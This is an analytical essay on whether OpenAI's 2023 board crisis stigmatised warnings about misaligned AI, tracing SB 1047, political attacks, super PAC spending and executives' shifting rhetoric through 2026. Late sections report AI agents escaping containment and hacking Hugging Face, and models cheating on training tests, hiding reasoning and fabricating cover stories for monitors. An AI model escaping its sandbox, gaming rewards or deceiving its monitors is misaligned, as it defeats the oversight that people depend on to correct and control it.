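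When Garry Tan of Y Combinator was shown a list of EA-affiliated organisations that supported SB-1047, he replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that effective accelerationists also tried to organise developers against the bill. Wiener told Goldman he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

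Commentators were even harsher. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, blamed the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires". The policy writer Dean Ball attacked the bill's sponsors in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which mentions effective altruism more often than any of the other articles. It appeared in Pirate Wires, which had also published Solana's attack on OpenAI's directors.

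| Text against SB 1047 | Mentions of EA | Uses of "doomer" and its variants | Mentions of the board crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midha, June 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the New World, August 2024 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ball, August 2024 | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Casado and Krishnan, August 2024 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Five texts are a small sample of a campaign that involved hundreds of companies, and lobbyists may have brought up OpenAI's board in private. But the last two texts don't mention the crisis even where it would have been natural to do so. Ball quoted an OpenAI employee who had called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", without adding that two people from that community had helped fire the employee's boss. Casado complained about people who fear AI and then go to work on it. He cited Leopold Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher who had refused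 to sign the OpenAI staff letter, but didn't mention the letter or the firing. Krishnan used the television series *Game of Thrones*, not the OpenAI crisis, as his example of zealots who turn on the people who let them in.

Two other remarks resemble comments on the crisis but don't refer to it. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Goldman that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". He was talking about the regulator that the bill would create, though an accelerationist could have described OpenAI's directors the same way. The Nation (2024) cited a report that Anthropic's founders had tried and failed to oust Altman in 2021, but the article was about Anthropic's efforts to weaken the bill and was not attacking doomers.

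The crisis was more useful to people who wanted regulation. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that their experience at OpenAI showed AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Wiener may also have had the crisis in mind when he wrote that voluntary safety commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership", though he did not name OpenAI.

Opponents of the safety law probably kept silent about the crisis largely because mentioning it would have reminded legislators how quickly OpenAI's internal safeguard had failed. The crisis was a poor argument against a safety law, though it was a good one against putting effective altruists on a company's board.

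### What the opponents objected to

The Markup (2024) reported that large companies objected mainly to SB 1047's testing requirements and other safety provisions. Most of the published arguments against the bill were unrelated to its sponsors' beliefs.

One objection was the cost of compliance. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that developers would need outside auditors, annual reviews and a certificate signed under penalty of perjury. Unlike large companies, startups would have to hire lawyers for this work. Wiener replied that startups were exempt, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm answered that several startups it funded had already raised more than that to train models, and that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. Midha asked whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries or earlier training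 runs that had failed.

Wiener was right that the bill would have covered few startups at first. But the firm had good reason to expect the number to grow, and the bill needed to address the firm's question about accounting.

The dispute over open-source software was harder to settle. Companies such as Meta publish models that anyone can download and modify, and many startups build products on them. Developers cannot control what strangers do with a published model, so the risk of liability might lead Meta to stop publishing. Midha compared such liability to holding a carmaker responsible for a crash in a car that its driver had modified. Wiener said he had amended the bill so that the duty to shut a model down ended once the model left the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz read the text differently, and the amendment did not remove the liability that worried Midha. Yacine Jernite,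 a researcher at the open-source company Hugging Face, agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable but thought the bill overlooked models that charities and groups of researchers train together.

Opponents also found the duties vague. A developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the bill's only explanation of the first phrase was that it did not mean certainty. AI researcher Andrew Ng said he would struggle to know how to comply, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a list of opponents from the industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes a think tank's phrase "chillingly vague enforcement regime".

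Some of the objections were wrong. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee how others might misuse their software. Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake is not a crime. He later removed most of the criminal liability anyway.

Casado argued more convincingly that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Someone could spend $1 million training a small model on secret weapons data and make it more dangerous than a general chatbot that cost a hundred times as much. He also wrongly expected AI progress to level off, but his point about size doesn't depend on that forecast.

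The main disagreement was over when to act. Casado thought the state should wait until researchers could show that AI added some danger beyond that of ordinary software, and he had seen no such evidence in about five years. Krishnan fairly summarized the opposing argument that if there is even a 1 or 2% chance of creating something smarter than people that goes wrong, it makes sense to take precautions before anyone can demonstrate the harm. People can hold either view without contempt for the other side.

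A useful test for telling criticism from stigma is whether an objection would be just as strong if a consumer group with no link to EA had sponsored the bill. All of these objections pass that test, as do parts of Ball's article. He reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, had co-founded a startup that might have sold services for complying with it. That was a real conflict of interest, and after Pirate Wires exposed it, Hendrycks said he would divest.

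The evidence does not support Ball's explanation of Wiener's motives. Open Philanthropy had funded groups that want more housing built, and one of them sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills in 2021. Given this relationship, Ball found it "not surprising" that Wiener agreed with EA about AI. But many politicians have accepted help on housing from groups whose donors also support other causes. Wiener also says that Y Combinator, one of the fiercest critics of his AI bill, was among the first he consulted in 2023. Ball's explanation applied stigma by association to a politician known mainly for his work on housing.

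Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, were the bill's most eminent supporters and were not easy to present as a fringe. Casado called them "two Canadian academics who have no experience in tech policy", and Ball wrote that they lent credibility to the doomers' rhetoric. Neither Casado nor Ball considered at length why Hinton and Bengio were worried.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August, Fortune (2024) reported, arguing that it would harm innovation and that the federal government should handle the matter. The state Assembly still passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, repeating the industry's warnings about the AI boom, and AI programmers who shared a house in San Francisco held an "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*).

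The doomer label probably did not decide the outcome. Both houses of the legislature had passed the bill despite months of insults. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, considered Andreessen Horowitz's campaign dishonest and very loud, but counted the firm as only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most influential. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had also opposed the bill, and she could argue against it without e/acc's vocabulary.

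### Vance and Sacks

In 2025 Krishnan joined the White House as an AI adviser, working with David Sacks. That February, Vice President J. D. Vance made the new administration's attitude clear at an AI summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also said governments should be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, since the rules may mostly protect that company.

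Vance mentioned neither OpenAI's board nor effective altruism. When he voiced suspicion of dominant companies, he was making the same regulatory capture argument that critics had made against Altman in the spring of 2023. The speech still mattered to anyone who worried about misaligned AI, because company leaders learned from it that the US government was no longer very interested in the subject. But a change of president and competition with China explain that loss of interest better than a boardroom dispute 15 months earlier.

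Sacks's attack on Anthropic was more personal. In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy and a co-founder, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he called it "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". On 14 October Sacks answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, thought the post intensified a frustration that had been building for months.

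Like the charge of "doom marketing", Sacks's accusation against Anthropic was about self-interest, while the EA-coup account was about sincere fear. Casado had offered a way to combine the two explanations, using the old saying about Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists support a ban on alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because they profit from selling alcohol illegally. Sacks treated Anthropic as a bootlegger, so his argument did not depend on there being sincere fanatics.

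He knew that story, having campaigned for Altman's return in November 2023, but his post doesn't mention it. The post also omits that OpenAI's directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, though this would have suited an attack on the company. When he attacked Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" a month later, he was returning to the complaint that Politico had reported before the crisis.

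Sacks greatly overstated Anthropic's role in state AI regulation when he called the company "principally responsible," though it had given him some cause for irritation by endorsing the narrower safety law that Wiener got through in California that September. In 2024 Dario Amodei had said that regulation of the kind in SB 1047 was premature. States also had reasons to regulate AI that didn't come from Anthropic. Colorado had passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in 2024, and it deals mostly with discrimination.

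Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman defended Anthropic and that Amodei rebutted Sacks by aligning himself with Vance. Amodei evidently thought it safer to claim that the vice president agreed with him than to defend fear of AI.

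### Leading the Future

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. It started with about $100 million, and Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards.

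Leading the Future had as much reason as any political group to remember the board crisis, since Brockman had lost his post as chairman and Andreessen had cheered on the attacks on doomers. Yet there is no known case of the group using the crisis against a candidate. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, described its targets as candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or limits on data centres. Choosing opponents by their policies is sensible for a super PAC, because few voters know what an effective altruist is and most have never had an opinion about OpenAI's former directors.

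Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had co-written an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. The super PAC spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The Intercept put the two networks' spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent in all primaries (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

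*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by the autumn the super PACs faced opposition from both parties and were changing tactics. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

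The overall results were also poor for the industry. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans they supported in the closest races lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that about $170 million of the combined $250 million came from cryptocurrency, so the combined record is a rough guide to AI's share of the defeat. Republicans also did badly in general that night. The results show that spending against stricter AI laws didn't guarantee success, but they don't prove that voters wanted such laws.

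Meanwhile, the industry's side also faced the old complaint about hidden money. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million. By 1 October 2026 he was telling OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to pay the second half, because the donations had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Garrison Lovely, who had disputed Semafor's account of the EA coup in 2023, drew on internal messages to report in Semafor that pressure from employees had forced the retreat (*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). Almost the whole staff had threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman and Brockman returned, but by 2026 Brockman's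 link to a campaign against AI regulation had become an embarrassment inside the company.

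## Whether the crisis changed what executives say

Altman had warned about superintelligence for years before the board fired him. In June 2025 he wrote on his blog that the "takeoff" towards it had started, and promised, "We'll all get better stuff." On 30 November 2026 he and Brockman published a far more worried essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. So he changed his tone at least twice, becoming more cheerful some time after spring 2023 and more worried again in 2026.

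The board crisis is one possible cause of the cheerful period. If it was the cause, and if it worked by making talk of misaligned AI costly, four things should be true:

1. Executives' public statements changed close to November 2023.
2. The change was larger at OpenAI, and at companies that shared its investors, than elsewhere.
3. Executives avoided misaligned AI in particular, and went on discussing other dangers such as terrorism and cybercrime.
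4. People inside these companies named the crisis as a reason for speaking differently, at least in private.

### Altman before and after the firing

In 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote that a superhuman machine did not have to be evil "to kill us all". He thought it more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, as in the paperclip argument, because it "simply doesn't care about us much either way". *OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage from the New Yorker's investigation of Altman.

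The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman about the dangers of AI before and after the crisis. In March 2023, Fridman raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Altman answered that there was "some chance of that", and that people had to acknowledge it or they would not put enough effort into preventing it. In March 2024, four months after the firing, Fridman asked Altman whether he was afraid of losing control of AGI. Altman said this was "not my top worry" at the time, but that he had worried about it more in the past and might do so again.

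The stigma explanation predicts a change like this at about this time. But the two interviews were a year apart, and the crisis lasted only five days of that year. Between the interviews, investors also roughly tripled OpenAI's valuation and governments began writing rules for AI. In the second interview, Altman volunteered that loss of control might one day be his main worry again, which an executive afraid of sounding like a doomer had no need to say.

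Altman's reluctance to slow down in 2024 and 2025 was not new, since he had opposed a general slowdown before the crisis. In the spring of 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful AI systems for six months. Altman replied that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, according to *Сем Альтман прагне уповільнити темпи розвитку штучного інтелекту* (Sizov, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site.

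By June 2025 the difference in tone was much larger. Altman still described alignment as an unsolved problem, but his example of a misaligned system was now the algorithm that keeps people scrolling through social media. That October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than a deliberate takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). An AI that changes what millions of people believe without anyone intending it is arguably misaligned too, so Altman had largely kept the subject while choosing less frightening examples.

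The timing doesn't fit the stigma explanation well. Within two days of the firing, Parlmer and Verdon were calling for doomers to be shut out, so the label should have hurt most in the following months. Yet Altman sounded only somewhat less worried in March 2024 and far more cheerful fifteen months later. These few statements can't date the change precisely, but they suggest it was gradual rather than sudden.

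### What OpenAI published

A company's website is a better sample of its language than a few interviews. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's site and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and counted how often each appeared per year. They also used software to cluster phrases by meaning, and manually reviewed the texts that mentioned ethics. They mainly wanted to know whether OpenAI talks about ethics, and found that only 16 of the 424 articles contain the word in any form, but their counts for other words are useful here.

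| Year | "Alignment" | "Safe" and "safety" | "Risk" | "Alignment" per 100 uses of "safe" and "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 24 | 12 | 17 |
| 2022 | 57 | 64 | 45 | 89 |
| 2023 | 37 | 384 | 203 | 10 |
| 2024 | 40 | 687 | 386 | 6 |
| 2025 (to July) | 18 | 322 | 199 | 6 |

The first three columns of counts come from Wilfley and colleagues and cover web articles only. The last column is simple division.

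The stigma explanation fits the overall trend in OpenAI's writing but fits the timing poorly. OpenAI wrote more and more about safety and risk while its use of "alignment" stayed roughly level, as one would expect if the company had begun to avoid that one topic. But "alignment" peaked in 2022 and fell by a third in 2023, a year that was almost over when the board acted. In 2024, the first full year after the crisis, OpenAI used the word slightly more often than in 2023. Its use relative to "safety" also fell sharply between 2022 and 2023, and much less afterwards.

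Yearly totals cannot show whether anything changed in November 2023, because the 2023 figure combines ten and a half months before the firing with six weeks after it. The raw counts also depend on how much OpenAI published. Comparing "alignment" with "safety" partly corrects for this, but "safety" covers everything from child protection to the control of superintelligence. OpenAI also had many more products to describe as safe in 2024 than in 2022.

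The word "alignment" is also a rough measure. One of the phrases that Wilfley and colleagues found is "deliberative alignment", OpenAI's name for a method of training models to reason about safety rules before they answer. A post about that method adds to the count even if it doesn't mention extinction. Altman's 2025 blog post, which applied the idea of alignment to social media, would also have added to the count if he had published it on OpenAI's site. Word counts also can't show why people chose the words. The figures would be the same if OpenAI's writers feared the doomer label, its lawyers preferred familiar terms, or its customers asked more questions about safety.

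Two smaller details point in opposite directions. OpenAI first filed *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its warning of February 2023, under "Safety & Alignment", but by 2025 the page appeared only under "Safety". OpenAI also published "Weak-to-strong generalization" on 14 December 2023, about three weeks after Altman's return. "Weak-to-strong generalization" tested whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. The researchers must have done most of the work before the crisis, but OpenAI could have delayed publication for a few months if it was afraid of the subject.

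### Companies with the same investors

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, mixed reassurance with warnings before the crisis and continued to do so afterwards, while rejecting the label "doomer". So Sam Altman softened his warnings more than Amodei did, as the stigma explanation predicts.

Most other explanations predict the same thing. OpenAI had the most popular consumer product in AI and sold it to people who wanted help with homework and emails. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses and had built its reputation on caution. Amodei would have had more to lose than Altman by going quiet about AI risk, whatever investors thought about effective altruists.

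The behaviour of OpenAI's investors is more informative. Sequoia stood to lose heavily if OpenAI collapsed. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in OpenAI, had reposted the demand that doomers be thrown out of polite company. In September 2024 both firms invested in Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion before it had a product. Its founder, Sutskever, had written the case against Altman.

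Sutskever is one of the most admired researchers in the field, and he changed sides during the crisis, so investors might have been less receptive to an unknown founder with the same opinions. Still, these two investors should have been the most likely to punish a founder for fearing misaligned AI, and Sutskever should have been the person most likely to remind them of the crisis.

### Other reasons for a softer tone

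Commercial pressure, competition with China, fear of regulation and the departure of safety staff could each have made executives quieter about misaligned AI. Executives under commercial pressure would play down any danger that put customers off, and more so as sales grew. Executives worried about China would talk about losing the race instead, especially after a strong Chinese model came out. Executives who feared regulation would go quiet while lawmakers were considering a bill that their warnings could justify. If departures were the cause, a company's language would change when particular people left. Under a stigma, executives would stay as worried as before and say so to people they trusted, but keep quiet in public because of what others might call them.

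The best evidence of how worried Altman was in private comes from OpenAI's "superalignment" team, whose job was to work out how to control machines much smarter than people. When OpenAI announced the team in the summer of 2023, it warned that failure could mean "human extinction" and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that the team got between 1 and 2%, according to the passages in Mowshowitz. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines "with the worst chips". OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

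Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati. She told him the promise had never been realistic. He later called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", meaning it kept worried researchers from leaving.

If these accounts are right, OpenAI's practical commitment was weak even when its public warnings were strongest. This suggests that Altman may not have been very worried to begin with, which makes it less likely that he stayed afraid and learned to hide it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the team existed before and after the crisis and nobody has said exactly when the shortage began.

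Mowshowitz has a simpler explanation, that Altman talked about danger when it was useful to him and played it down when it wasn't. In OpenAI's early years, such talk helped recruit idealistic researchers for less than they could have earned elsewhere, but it is less useful to a company selling subscriptions to the public. Mowshowitz thinks Altman may even have stayed candid for longer than was good for business. This account is plausible, but it doesn't rule out stigma, since a damaging label would give someone acting in his own interest another reason to change the subject.

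The crisis could also have changed OpenAI's language through departures rather than stigma. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Sutskever was left at odds with the company he had helped to found. He and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. These were the people most likely to insist that OpenAI's statements mention loss of control, so their departures could have reduced the warnings even if nobody feared being called a doomer.

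People who left OpenAI or stayed have mostly given other reasons for what changed. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about commercial pressure. In a January 2025 blog post, Altman called the firing "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He was drawing a lesson about boards, and "well-meaning" is a kinder description of the directors than the EA-coup account would suggest.

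Such public statements are weak evidence in either direction. An executive who keeps quiet about misaligned AI for fear of being called a "doomer" would probably not say so publicly, since that would invite the label. Messages between executives and their press officers, or early drafts of speeches with the warnings crossed out, would be much better evidence. Because the lawyers in Musk's case were arguing about who had betrayed a charity, they had no reason to look for such documents.

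### The employees who warned in June 2024

Some people in the industry were still willing to speak about extinction half a year after the crisis. Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* that thirteen current and former employees of the two companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI on 4 June 2024. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. The letter listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction.

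The signatories wanted companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers to the board and to regulators, and to promise not to retaliate against those who went public when other routes failed. They also wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to make AI companies accept oversight, an apparent reference to OpenAI's board crisis in November.

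Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In the letter, the signatories cited confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation by their employers. An accountant who reports fraud may want to stay anonymous for the same reasons, even though worrying about fraud carries no stigma, so the signatories' anonymity doesn't necessarily reflect a stigma on concern about AI.

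The letter shows that people who knew OpenAI well still raised the subject of extinction after the crisis, and that some of them used the crisis to argue for more oversight. It provides little evidence about chief executives, who have more to lose and must satisfy more people.

### A new account of the firing

If the firing gave the doomer label its force, a different account of the firing should weaken the label. Such an account reached a wide audience in spring 2026, first in the New Yorker and then in an Oakland courtroom.

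Farrow and Marantz centred their roughly 18,000-word profile of Altman on the firing, under a headline about whether people could trust him. They reported that when the directors pressed him on a call after the firing to admit to a pattern of deception, he said, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters he did not recall saying this. They also found that many employees were shocked when OpenAI published no full report of the WilmerHale review. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received a spoken briefing on it. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and some directors thought the doubts might require another investigation.

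A dispute between Altman and colleagues who cared about safety had apparently turned into talk of a coup years before the board fired him. According to notes by Dario Amodei, Altman summoned him and his sister Daniela before they left OpenAI in 2020 and said he had heard on "good authority" that they were plotting a coup. The executive whom Altman had named as his source denied it in front of them. Altman remembers accusing the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

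At the trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central question as whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. Journalists had investigated the directors' beliefs in November 2023, but by May 2026 they were writing about Altman's honesty. They may have reconsidered, but the shift was at least partly due to the court's decision to keep extinction out of the case.

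This removed much of the factual basis for treating the firing as an example of what doomers do when they get power. But corrections usually reach fewer people than the stories they correct. An investor who decided in 2023 that effective altruists had wrecked OpenAI may never have read the New Yorker article, and by 2026 he may have forgotten why he distrusted them.

### The attack on Altman's home

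On 10 April 2026, days after the New Yorker published its investigation, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, identified the accused as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a Texan who had checked into a hotel in the city a few days earlier. In June the police were looking for a young woman who had called the hotel for him and might have helped him. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported new details about his mental health from a hearing on 8 July.

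An attack like this could have added more to the stigma of the doomer label than the firing did. One accelerationist had called the board's decision a "doomer terrorist opening salvo" when four directors had only signed a document. This time, officers found a manifesto that advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors.

But *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, placed the firebombing in a wave of threats that grew out of the public's "mounting opposition to AI" rather than treating it as the work of one movement. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. Another man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees over what he considered theft. Effective altruists don't object to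 AI as theft, and it would be odd for someone who thought only Anthropic's competitors were reckless to target Anthropic.

Ellis and colleagues also reported that the threats had led executives to reconsider how they talked about their products, which is another reason for changing their language, unrelated to November 2023. Altman's next major text, *Our principles*, may be an example. Writing sixteen days after the attack, Altman (2026) was hopeful about human flourishing and warned about power ending up in a few hands. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* pointed out that he barely mentioned AGI, which he had discussed in much stronger terms eleven months earlier. He may have chosen calmer words because someone had tried to burn down his house, or because the New Yorker had just asked whether one man should hold so much power.

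If the attack gave the label new force, the effect was brief. Less than four months later, more than a thousand people who worked in AI were publicly calling for a way to slow it down.

### The warnings return

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their secure environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI stopped training the model involved while its researchers worked on better containment. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt very sharply, and Sizov thought it was part of the reason Altman softened his opposition to a slowdown.

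At the end of that month, staff at the leading companies published a letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI researchers and executives at Meta. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said AI might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

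Altman still criticized some of the people who had been saying so for years. In the same period he said that much of the talk about safety had a real basis, but that much of it came from people who wanted to concentrate power, perhaps without quite realizing it. In August he repeated his fear that control of AI might end up with too few people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). That danger comes from people, so a chief executive can discuss it without mentioning machines that pursue their own goals.

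The next push came in early September, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. On 11 September, The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with other companies. By 14 September he was saying in public that a greater focus on safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

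Politicians had also changed what they said about AI. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told an audience in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Nineteen months later, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported that President Trump insisted he was not downplaying the risk.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. Employees were particularly worried about misaligned AI. Models were learning to cheat on the tests that reward them during training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. One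 researcher said models smarter than their makers would "be able to trick us successfully". Some staff feared executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Three years earlier, accelerationists would have called several of these people decels. Mills's sources stayed anonymous, but employees who discuss their company's secret models with a reporter have reason to withhold their names whatever their opinions are.

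Six days later Altman wrote that he would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted that Amodei had published an essay only hours before, asking for a "speed limit" on AI. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. From then on, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei had previously called for 60. Altman had stopped warning about AI while Amodei continued, but that day the two said much the same thing.

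### Faded, weak or outweighed

The return of warnings has at least three possible explanations. The stigma may have faded with time, it may never have been strong enough to silence a chief executive, or the events of 2026 may have alarmed executives enough that they spoke despite it.

Simple fading is the least convincing of these explanations, because it would have produced a gradual return to talking about risk, and Altman's statements do not seem to have changed gradually. In April 2026 he was still writing mainly about who would hold power. In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* said that powerful systems must remain aligned with human intent and under human control, but only in one sentence of a mostly hopeful text. Altman's calls for a slowdown began within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and became more urgent after Coxon's resignation.

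The label had not disappeared either. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Duncan (2026) answered Coxon's resignation with a long history of the rationalist community around Yudkowsky. He described its "salvation stories", abusive experiments and race science, and argued that this past matters now that its former members want the public to trust them about AI. Coxon's claim was about what people at AI companies believe, and the sex lives of rationalists in Berkeley have no bearing on whether he was right, although it is fair to ask who is giving a warning and what else they have been wrong about. Duncan's response is another example of stigma by association, but a single personal essay cannot show how common it still was.

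It is harder to tell whether the stigma was weak or whether events outweighed it, because both explanations fit the dates. An executive who had never cared about the label would have spoken up in July 2026, and so would one who cared about it a little but was very worried about the escaped agents. Speaking up also became less risky for company leaders once a thousand colleagues had done so, since nobody can shun a whole industry. The investors' behaviour suggests that the stigma was weak, because Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz backed Sutskever in 2024, before any AI had hacked anything on its own initiative and given them a reason to overlook the label.

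Another possible explanation for the new warnings is self-interest. Sizov pointed out that large companies may gain from exaggerating the danger of their own systems. To show how hard it is to separate safety from money, he mentioned that Dean Ball had described Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model that anyone can download, as a threat to the economics of the leading American companies. Ball, who had attacked the doomers behind SB 1047, now worked for OpenAI. If a slowdown protects the companies already in front, some of the new warnings may be as self-interested as the earlier cheerfulness, which would make them weak evidence about stigma.

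*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could "escape human control" while racing to build it first, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The first signatories included Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded; the leaders of PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems; and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, whom *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) singled out.

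Verdon predicted that nobody would trust doomers again. Three years later, he put his name on a list with some of the most committed doomers in the world, as did Nobel laureates, Fields medallists and a former president of Y Combinator. Fewer of them would have done so if being associated with doomers still did people much harm.

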